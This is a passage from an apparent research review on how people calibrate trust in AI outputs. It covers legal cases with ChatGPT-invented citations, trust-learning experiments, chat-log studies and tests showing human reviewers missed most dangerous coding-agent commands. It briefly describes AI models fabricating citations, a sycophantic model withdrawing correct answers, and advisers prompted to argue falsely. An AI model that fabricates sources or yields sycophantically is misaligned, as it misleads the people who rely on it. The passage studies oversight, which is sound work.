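Even the better reports can be wrong about how serious a problem is. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 supposed security flaws that an AI scanning service run by Anthropic reported in November 2026. The maintainers accepted only five as security flaws but found that another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw, so the scanner might have done somewhat better under the old rules.

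The maintainers now look for evidence they can test. In October 2026 they began handling less serious reports in public, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* Stenberg invites anyone to comment on them. He also asks reporters for a short introduction in their own words, a suggested fix and, above all, a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw. AI has made reproducers easy to write, but they are still useful because the maintainers can run them and see whether the flaw occurs.

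Some other projects have had trouble with poor AI-written code changes, but Stenberg wrote in January 2026 that curl had not. About 200 automatic checks run on each proposed change, and the maintainers don't need to spend time on one until it passes. Curl therefore had little trouble with AI-written text where computers did most of the checking, though it struggled where people had to do it.

### Invented cases in court

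Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a decision exists. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of similar incidents, lists ten invented items for that case.

The judge attached one of the invented decisions to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then copied in the full text of the invented decision, with links that led to other fake cases. Within days they removed the text and added warnings.

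The publicity might have been expected to end the problem. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called this naive. The database has grown quickly since:

| Date | Cases listed worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
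| May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill, a legal software vendor |

The last two rows of figures imply an average of about five new entries a day, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. About 90 percent of the cases listed in December 2025 dated from that year.

These figures do not measure how reliable citations are. Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Nobody has counted how many filings contain only real citations, so there is no error rate for the years before or after ChatGPT. The count could rise because more people used AI or judges checked more carefully, even if each user made fewer mistakes. It also leaves out every invented case that nobody noticed. The great majority of legal citations may still be real.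 If so, a citation is still a good cue, though people should check it.

According to UNC Law Library, about 60 percent of the American cases involved people representing themselves, and about 40 percent involved lawyers. Much of the burden falls on judges and opposing lawyers, who have to look for decisions that don't exist. They are sometimes compensated. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in New York made one lawyer pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. Most penalties are smaller. In the decisions that Charlotin lists from late April and early May 2026, people representing themselves usually got a warning, while lawyers who had to pay mostly owed between $1,000 and $8,000.

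Sometimes the decision-maker who is supposed to catch false citations accepts them, which is over-reliance in the full sense. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court found invented citations in a case, overturned the trial court's order, and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Two weeks earlier, a court in Québec had annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on sources that didn't exist.

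Courts have mostly responded by punishing offenders one at a time. In late May 2026 Florida's supreme court went further and began requiring filings to include a statement that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This is as easy to state as it was to tell curl's maintainers that a report involved no AI. But a court can enforce the statement better than curl could, because it can punish a lawyer by name, whereas a bug reporter can open a new account.

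### How long the changes took

| Who responded | Start of the problem | Change in practice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal databases | An invented case in a judge's opinion, June 2023 | Removed the text and added warnings | Days |
| Employers on Freelancer.com | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Gave tailoring less weight | Began within months |
| curl | Polished false reports, late 2023 | Stopped paying for reports | About 25 months |
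| Florida's supreme court | *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Required verification of citations | About 35 months |

The delays depend on when one starts counting. The quality of curl's reports fell mostly in 2025, so one could say its maintainers took about a year to respond. Other courts may have acted before Florida's. Scientific journals have no date to list, although reviewers may have started marking down AI prose well before any journal changed its rules.

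The quickest changes were those people could make without anyone else's agreement. An employer could stop giving weight to tailored proposals. The maintainers of curl had to deal with the false bug reports themselves, but they hesitated to stop paying for reports because the payments had also attracted skilled researchers and, by the end, reports of 87 genuine flaws. A court can change its rules only for everyone at once, including the many people whose citations are real.

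People may also learn less from being punished in court than it seems. Many who represent themselves probably have only one case, so they have little use for the lesson by the time a judge warns them. They are like a mayfly that lays all her eggs on a road and has no later chance to choose better, although other people can read about their cases and learn from them.

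## How fast people recalibrate in learning experiments

People in an experiment can face the same kind of choice dozens of times, unlike a litigant with a single case, and find out after each choice whether they were right. Easier conditions for recalibration are hard to imagine, so these experiments give a rough upper limit on how fast overseers might learn at work.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran such an experiment online with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest ten percent. They judged whether the AI was right and found out at once, earning a cent for each correct judgment. There were equal numbers of each colour, so watching the dots didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so always trusting or always distrusting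 it would score about 50 percent, and people had to learn what its confidence meant to do better.

The researchers randomly put people into four groups, each with a different relationship between confidence and accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
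| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The AI's confidence was equally informative in all four groups, and someone who knew how to interpret it could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first. By the end, they accepted 19 percent of its wrong answers and 92 percent of its right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

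People with the reversed AI improved by 27 points on average, about as much as the others. But they started below 50 percent because they trusted its confident answers, which were mostly wrong, and many were still doing poorly at the end. Over the last 20 rounds, 44 percent of them scored no better than 60 percent, compared with less than 15 percent in each of the other groups.

### A rule for learning from errors

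Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model that gives each person two changing quantities. *Baseline trust*, *b*, is how much the person trusts the AI regardless of its stated confidence. *Sensitivity*, *w*, is how much their trust rises with that confidence. If *w* is zero, they ignore the AI's confidence, and if *w* is negative, they trust confident answers less than unconfident ones.

The model uses log-odds, which turn a probability *p* into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This is 0 for 50 percent, about 2.2 for 90 percent and −2.2 for 10 percent. Each round has three steps:

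1. The person sees the AI's confidence and forms a belief about how likely the answer is to be right: log-odds of belief = *b* + *w* × log-odds of confidence.
2. They learn the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is the outcome minus their belief.
3. They correct both quantities. *b* changes by a learning rate × the error, and *w* changes by its own learning rate × the error × the log-odds of confidence.

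The correction rule comes from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning. It means that people learn most when an outcome surprises them.

According to the model, the average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, and so expected an answer with 50 percent confidence to be right 65 percent of the time. Suppose the overconfident AI gives an answer with 90 percent confidence. The log-odds of the person's belief are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2 = 2.12, which corresponds to 89 percent. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. After wrong answers, the average learning rates in this group were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, which gives:

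new *b* = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19

new *w* = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.59

After one confident mistake, the next time the AI states 90 percent confidence, the person will think its answer is 82 percent likely to be right instead of 89 percent. They would still accept the answer.

Such corrections add up over 50 rounds. The starting values imply that people at first considered an answer more likely right than wrong if the AI's confidence was above about 30 percent. By the end, people with the overconfident AI required confidence of about two-thirds, fairly close to the best cut-off of 75 percent.

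People with the reversed AI differed widely in how fast they learned. In the model, the average learning rate for sensitivity after a wrong answer was 0.50 for those who learned and 0.015 for those who didn't. At the first rate, the same confident mistake lowers *w* from 0.69 to −0.29, so the person starts to treat high confidence as a sign of error after a single mistake. At the second rate, *w* falls only to 0.66. However, Li and Steyvers estimated these rates from the same choices they used to sort people into learners and non-learners, so the rates don't explain why only some people learned.

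The non-learners' average sensitivity to the AI's confidence ended at almost exactly zero. On average, they had stopped following it but had not begun to trust the AI less when it was more confident. This is a partial escape from the trap, since ignoring a misleading cue is better than trusting it.

### Learning without being told the answer

People in that experiment always found out whether the AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't find out. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false.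 It built up a track record in the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

The third experiment, with 420 people, offers the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. Each participant had answered the last question correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average, so the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer. The table shows how often people who had conversations with the adviser adopted its answer.

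| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the adviser with the good record much more often. Without feedback, they did not clearly distinguish between advisers, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. The second experiment gave no feedback and ended with a question people were unsure about. They adopted the adviser's answer about 90 percent of the time, whatever its record.

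The 67 percent figure shows that people had learned from the adviser's record, but this learning also left them open to error. They gave up a correct answer because an adviser that had always been right told them to. A good record is also a cue, and this one misled them as soon as the adviser changed.

People without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81 percent of its true claims and 48 percent of its false ones. But resisting a false claim did not make them warier of the adviser later. In the second experiment, people said afterwards that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one, although they had followed both equally.

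Feedback did not fully solve the problem either. The first experiment gave feedback but ended with a question people were unsure about, and 61 percent adopted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong all four times. With only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Four conversations may not have been enough to convince most of them that the adviser would be wrong again.

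Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is more easily lost than gained. In the fourth experiment, when the model disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had a track record, they adopted its answer 83 percent of the time. When human advisers, who were other participants, disagreed with them, they adopted the adviser's answer 50 percent of the time. By the last conversation, people adopted the model's answer in 90 percent of disagreements if it had been right every time and 55 percent if it had been right half the time.

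The third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. People followed the always-right adviser 67 percent of the time with feedback and 38 percent without, a gap probably too large to be chance. Trust may have had little room to grow in the fourth experiment because it started so high.

Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, people adopted the model's answer 83 percent of the time and the human advisers' 65 percent. The model may have argued better, since its messages were about four times as long and the human advisers often knew little about the question, so the gap does not necessarily mean that people trusted AI more than humans. The researchers also did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, although nearly everyone who had the model guessed correctly. A good record hardly helped the human advisers, perhaps because their explanations were weak even when their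 answers were right.

### Beliefs that seem not to move

Whether someone accepts an AI's answer shows only whether their trust has crossed the threshold for accepting it. To track smaller changes in trust, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 2026) had 240 people do ten rounds each of three tasks with a simulated assistant. It was right 30 percent of the time at checking grammar, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about images. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

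On average, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, prescribes. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. After another wrong answer the tally is seven out of eleven, so their estimate should fall to 64 percent. Someone who revises half as far would estimate 67 percent.

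People also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy with images.

In a later paper, *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that the average was misleading, because 67.3 percent of people's stated beliefs did not change after feedback. When people did change a belief, they moved it about 95 percent as far as Bayes' rule requires.

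A person's belief can change while their report stays the same, so we can't conclude from the reports that people ignored two-thirds of the feedback and learned almost perfectly from the rest. Suppose a person's belief falls from 70 percent to 67 after one error and to 64 after a second, and they round to the nearest ten. They will report 70, then 70 again, then 60. The first error seems to have had no effect and the second a large one, although the belief moved three points each time. Rounding could therefore produce both the many unchanged reports and the large movements among the others. People may also leave a slider alone because they are tired or think a small change isn't worth reporting.

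Some of the unchanged reports may still come from people who learned nothing. The data can't distinguish them from people who learned but didn't report a change, and ten rounds per task are too few to identify how each person was learning. People were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they expected. This is consistent both with real learning and with people not bothering to report changes below some threshold.

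### After a run of confident errors

An earlier experiment tested whether people regain trust after a system fails for a while and then recovers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to ten cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly, given its stated confidence. Confidence was a good guide for most of the 60 questions, but for one group the AI was confident and wrong on questions 11 to 15. Over the rest of the game, this group bet about 5 cents at a time, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such run of errors.

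Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five of them were again about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who had seen none (90 and 92 percent correct), but their general level of trust was still lower, and they bet 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. Accuracy recovered less fully among people who had seen other numbers of errors, ranging from 82 to 88 percent.

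When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia, people lowered their bets on both kinds, though by about half as much on the kind without the errors. Like the belief that carried over from grammar to images, this suggests that people form one overall impression of a system.

Everyone in this game learned whether the AI was right, however little they bet. At work, someone who stops using a system after a bad week gets no further evidence about it, so trust may recover even more slowly. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar short-term effect. Feedback generally raised trust over time, but after the AI's advice misled people, they trusted it less and did worse on the next task.

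### When an update changes the errors

An update can make an AI system more accurate and still leave its users worse off, because they have learned where the old version goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A player who accepted Marvin's answer won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The player could instead have the object checked, for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares. Players who worked out the pattern could have those objects checked and accept Marvin's answer on the rest.

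Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent for some players. When the update only removed errors, so that Marvin was still wrong about small blue squares but now right about large ones, players did better than those whose Marvin stayed the same. When the update introduced errors on other objects, players did worse than those who kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern.

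Before the update, a player who knows the pattern accepts 80 answers in 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose that after the update Marvin makes 15 errors in 100, all on objects the player has learned to trust. A player who keeps using the old pattern then accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, compared with $1 for accepting every answer.

Ordinary retraining can change which cases a program gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues retrained simple programs that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. With more data the programs became better overall, but they got right only 40 to 76 percent of the cases that the earlier versions had got right.

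Current AI systems can also change in ways that matter to users while their scores stay the same. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified the same 12 mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart, with a model update in between. It got seven right each time, but not the same seven. Twelve tasks are too few to show how common this is.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses "update opacity" to mean users' difficulty understanding what an update has changed, and argues that this slows recalibration. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea to changes around the model, such as a redesigned interface or different oversight procedures. Users may not notice that a system has become worse, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which they often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance.

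*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) used data from an earlier chess experiment to measure how quickly people respond to a sudden decline in the accuracy of AI advice. Players chose a move, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the advice was right 80 percent of the time in the first 20 rounds and 20 percent of the time in the last ten.

| Rounds | Share of final moves that were good |
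|---|---|
| 11–20, before the decline | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% |

The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the drop came from the advice. In the first five rounds after the decline, players did about as well as if they had copied the AI every time. In the last five rounds, only 8.3 percent of those Liu could assess got back to at least 90 percent of their earlier level. That standard is demanding because the players' earlier level depended on good advice, so some of them might not have reached it even by ignoring the AI completely.

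### The biologists' predictions

Greggor and colleagues' account of animal learning suggests that people will not recalibrate unless they see the outcomes of their choices. Jones and colleagues' experiments largely support this, but outside feedback isn't always necessary. In two earlier studies they describe, people came to favour better advisers without it. In one, people guessed the dates of historical events, and a wildly wrong date could reveal an adviser's ignorance. An overseer who knows the subject may be able to learn from an AI system's mistakes in the same way.

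Feedback is not always enough, either. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped in the experiments they reviewed, whereas Li and Steyvers found that people learned quickly. A likely reason for the difference is that Li and Steyvers gave people a single cue that almost fully predicted the outcome. When people have to weigh several weaker cues, any one bad outcome might be due to chance.

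The animal research also suggests that reversing a cue should be harder than rescaling it, because an animal has to hold back its old response. Li and Steyvers's results fit this. Most people with an overconfident or underconfident AI adjusted, which only required moving their cut-off, while many people with the reversed AI did not. But biologists test reversal learning by changing the rule partway through, which Li and Steyvers never did. Their participants had to override an assumption they had brought with them, perhaps after years of dealing with confident people.

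None of these experiments tested set shifting, or switching to a different kind of cue, which should be harder still. Confidence was equally informative in all four of Li and Steyvers's groups, so no participant had to discover that it was uninformative. This gap matters because the audits of current models suggest that some cues, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence, are closer to uninformative than to reversed.

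### Fifty quick trials and real work

Li and Steyvers's 50 rounds took about nine minutes. In that time the AI made about 25 errors, and participants learned of every one within seconds. An editor who uses a system that is right 95 percent of the time and discovers one in five of its errors would need 2,500 answers to learn of 25 errors. At ten answers per working day, that would take about a year, and the developer would probably have updated the system before then.

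The editor would also learn less from each answer. In Sánchez's tests, even the answers Claude Fable 5 was less confident about were right more than 60 percent of the time. A correct answer given with less confidence is therefore unsurprising, and the editor would need to check many answers to learn how confidence relates to accuracy.

Real work has some advantages over these experiments. A cent per correct answer gives people little reason to think hard, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy. Li and Steyvers's participants had no way to check an answer for themselves, whereas an editor can open the report and hear about errors that colleagues have found. Each experiment took place in a single sitting, so none can show whether people remember the lesson a week later.

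The most serious difference may be that people at work partly choose which errors they discover. Participants in these experiments got feedback on every answer or on none, whereas an editor may check only the answers that look doubtful. Similarly, people in Sah and colleagues' experiment were less likely to pay for feedback on a confident adviser. An editor who trusts polished answers and checks only the rest could find errors for years, all in unpolished answers, and take this as evidence that polish is a good cue.

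## How people check AI in everyday use and over weeks

In everyday use, people decide for themselves which AI answers to question, and records of their conversations show some of those decisions. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 AI answers, each with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections. ShareChat contains publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who had opted in.

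A language model sorted users' replies to AI answers into *checking* (asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"), *challenging* (disputing the answer or proposing a correction) and *accepting* (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim and received a reply that engaged with it. One person reviewed 200 messages of each kind and agreed with 89 percent of the checking labels and 92 percent of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

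People probably question a smaller share of all the answers they read than Biswas and Lin found, because Biswas and Lin could study an answer only if the user wrote back. This leaves out everyone who believed an answer and left without replying.

In 31.9 percent of the 368,644 cases, the answer invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent of the answers contained a web address. Both figures are rough. The program that looked for such language was right in about two-thirds of the 20 or so cases that a person reviewed, which would lower the first figure to about 21 percent. The second may be too low, because ShareChat's records of ChatGPT and Gemini conversations leave out separate lists of sources that users may have seen. Still, answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address (correlation 0.03).

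### Which answers people question

Biswas and Lin compared answers with and without certain features, adjusting for topic, answer length and AI model. In the table, 1.10 means that answers with the feature received 10 percent more checks (or challenges) per acceptance.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 0.96 (could be chance) | 1.08 |
| Hedges | 1.10 | 1.04 |
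| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address (with a looser adjustment for the AI model) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Most of these features were associated with more checking and more challenging. Only hedges were clearly linked to one more than the other, and their link to checking was only slightly stronger. The difference was larger when people wanted technical help, where hedged answers drew more checks (1.08) but fewer challenges (0.86). When people were looking for information, refusals were more strongly associated with challenges (2.93) than with checks (1.83).

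Wording had much larger effects in the laboratory, where few people relied on an answer that opened with "I'm not sure". The difference may be partly because Biswas and Lin counted any hedge, even "may be". Their program found hedges in 62 percent of Grok's answers, so most of those hedges were probably much milder than "I'm not sure". Answers on disputed subjects may also cite more research and provoke more disagreement, without the citations causing the disagreement. And if confident wording satisfies people, some will leave without replying, so their reactions won't be in the data.

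Overall, the features of an answer predicted poorly what the user did next, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The topic, the kind of request and how far the conversation had gone predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

Checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable replies, users questioned more than 70 percent of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0 percent) than help with writing (5.2 percent).

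Users challenged 34.6 percent of AI answers right after challenging the previous one, compared with 10.1 percent after accepting it. Most of this gap of about 25 points comes from differences between conversations, such as a sceptical user or a model that keeps failing at a hard task. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation, about 18 points remained. That leaves at most about six points for one challenge leading to the next, which could happen if catching a mistake makes a user warier for the rest of the conversation.

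### What the records can't show

These records don't show whether the answers were right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users question 287 of the 1,000. They might have questioned all 100 wrong answers, which would mean they were very good at telling wrong answers from right ones, or only about 29, which is what they would catch by questioning answers at random. The rate of questioning is 28.7 percent in both cases.

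The records don't show what users believed, either. A user who confirmed the claim in the source and carried on counts as accepting it, and so does one who had doubts but didn't act on them. Even visible checking may not achieve much, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the same system that gave the answer, and a sycophantic model may withdraw a correct answer.

Surveys can cover checking that happens outside the conversation. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from ChatGPT and similar systems. Of the 187 who used such systems, 68 percent said they had come across these errors. 49 percent said the errors had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss of trust and 31 percent a large one. Some of those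 who lost trust first learned of the problem from an example in the survey.

Few people said they had given up the tools. One went back to Google for information, and another had become more suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. 38 percent said they always verified what they were told, 51 percent said they did so selectively, and 11 percent said they never did. The 38 percent figure is probably too high, since some of them also said they accepted AI summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

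Some participants checked answers only when they looked doubtful. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". About a quarter of participants instead checked more carefully when a mistake would matter more. This rule doesn't depend on how an answer looks, so it should sometimes expose errors in polished answers and give people a chance to adjust how much they trust the AI.

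### Studies that follow people over time

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Unlike a single survey, this can show how habits develop.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
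| Confident they can check solutions to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Confident they can solve difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |

People seemed to rely on AI more as they became less sure that they could check it. However, the table doesn't follow a fixed group, because some participants left between surveys and others joined. Students made up 43 percent of the first group and 61 percent of the third. The published figures don't give a drop-out rate. With so few people, the differences between the first and third surveys could easily be due to chance. People may also have become less confident because they discovered that checking was harder than they had thought, so lower confidence isn't necessarily a bad sign.

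Hümmer and colleagues also report that, in the third survey, 93.8 percent of people who had used ChatGPT believed the solution to the hardest of four test problems was correct, while only 47.8 percent of solutions were. The accuracy figure appears to cover everyone surveyed, not just ChatGPT users, so the 46-point gap compares different groups and can't be used to measure overconfidence.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether working with an accurate AI system improves people's own judgment. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

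The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed, but people did not get better at judging news without it. Their accuracy at the start of a session was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by 15.3 points, almost entirely because they missed more fake items.

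Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall may come from short-term dependence on the chatbot or from mental fatigue. The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so it can't separate these explanations or rule out that the later items were harder. The failure to improve is less surprising given that each person discussed only 12 items in the whole month. It still matters for an overseer, who needs some independent judgment to notice when an AI system is wrong.

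Trust can also grow when people get no evidence about accuracy. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Of the 1,107 who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the researchers analysed data from 992. Some people used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that knew their answers to a questionnaire, and the rest used one with no personal information.

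People rated all three versions as more competent with each session, by about 0.14 points a day, and also as more useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to this rise. Their ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's responses were did not change. People apparently came to think more highly of the chatbot without finding its answers any better, perhaps because it had become familiar. We can't tell from the study whether the higher ratings were a mistake, because relationship advice rarely has a right answer to look up and five days is a short time to see whether it worked.

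### How experienced users supervise coding agents

AI companies can follow many more people than these studies did. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally had to approve each command and file change, but they could turn on automatic approval for a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' approval choices vary with experience, using data on people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

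According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from reviewing each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

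This could be good calibration. People who have watched an agent succeed hundreds of times have reason to trust it more, and the rise in interruptions suggests they haven't stopped paying attention. But a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while one who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

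The figures also don't necessarily show that individual users changed their behavior. To reach 750 sessions between late September and the report's publication in February, a user would have needed about five a day, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then. Anthropic adds, in the text of the report reprinted by The Greek Courier, that some users may simply have changed the default setting to suit their preferences as they learned the product. The agent also improved over the same months, which would justify giving it more freedom.

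Data on individual approvals point more towards habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and someone who read every one might approve just as many. To find out whether people read the commands, researchers have to include some that should be refused.

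Anthropic ran such a test before making auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. In this mode, a program called a classifier decides which commands to block. Hyrax, a software website, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

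Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. The drop within a session fits this explanation, since an agent is unlikely to become much safer in that time. But fatigue accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept catching 17 percent throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Perhaps they couldn't recognise the danger even when fresh, or weren't reading closely from the start.

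The test supported a change that Anthropic wanted to make, and testers may behave differently from people working on their own code. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve commands by reflex. This may be partly right, but people also have more reasons to reject plans than commands, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

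People can quickly form a habit of using AI even when it brings them no benefit. In the last of three experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 592 people did small tasks such as finding a spelling mistake. Those who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5 percent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 percent among those who had done the first two alone. People who chose AI took about seven seconds longer on average, but those who had started with AI were less likely to recognise that working alone was faster. The experiment took place in a single session, so the habit may not last.

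### What remains unmeasured

People in Li and Steyvers' experiment found out immediately whether each answer was right. Participants in the studies of everyday settings got no comparable feedback. A programmer sees quickly that a program won't run, but may not notice for months that an approved command exposed a password. Rani and colleagues' participants heard the correct answer within minutes, but they heard it from the chatbot, and only a dozen times in a month.

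Researchers have studied separate parts of how people check AI. Biswas and Lin recorded how people responded to answers of unknown accuracy, and Ryser and colleagues recorded what people said they did. Anthropic's test measured how often people caught dangerous commands, but not whether the same people improved over months. Nobody appears to have tracked whether people give less weight to fluency, confidence or citations after months of using AI, or whether they question wrong answers more often than right ones.

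Researchers could answer the second of these questions from existing records if experts graded a sample of the answers. Following people over time would take far more work. Suppose users accept 80 percent of wrong answers in their first month and 60 percent a year later. To detect that improvement reliably, researchers would need about 80 wrong answers from each period. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, they would have to grade about 1,600 answers per period to find them. They would also have to track what users looked up elsewhere and account for every update to the system during the year.

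## Trials of remedies

Conservation managers can change a trap instead of waiting for the trapped animals to learn. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, by Robertson and Blumstein, describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to make the trap less attractive. Male giant jewel beetles used to mob discarded beer bottles and ignore females because the bottles were brown with bumps around the base. When the manufacturer removed the bumps, the males went back to the females.

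Managers can also improve what the animal finds when it follows the cue. Young African penguins look for cold, chlorophyll-rich water, which used to hold plenty of sardines and anchovies, but fishing fleets have taken most of the fish. Experimental fishing closures helped more chicks survive and raised the population's growth rate by up to 1 percent a year. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, since the South African population has been shrinking by 5.6 percent a year.

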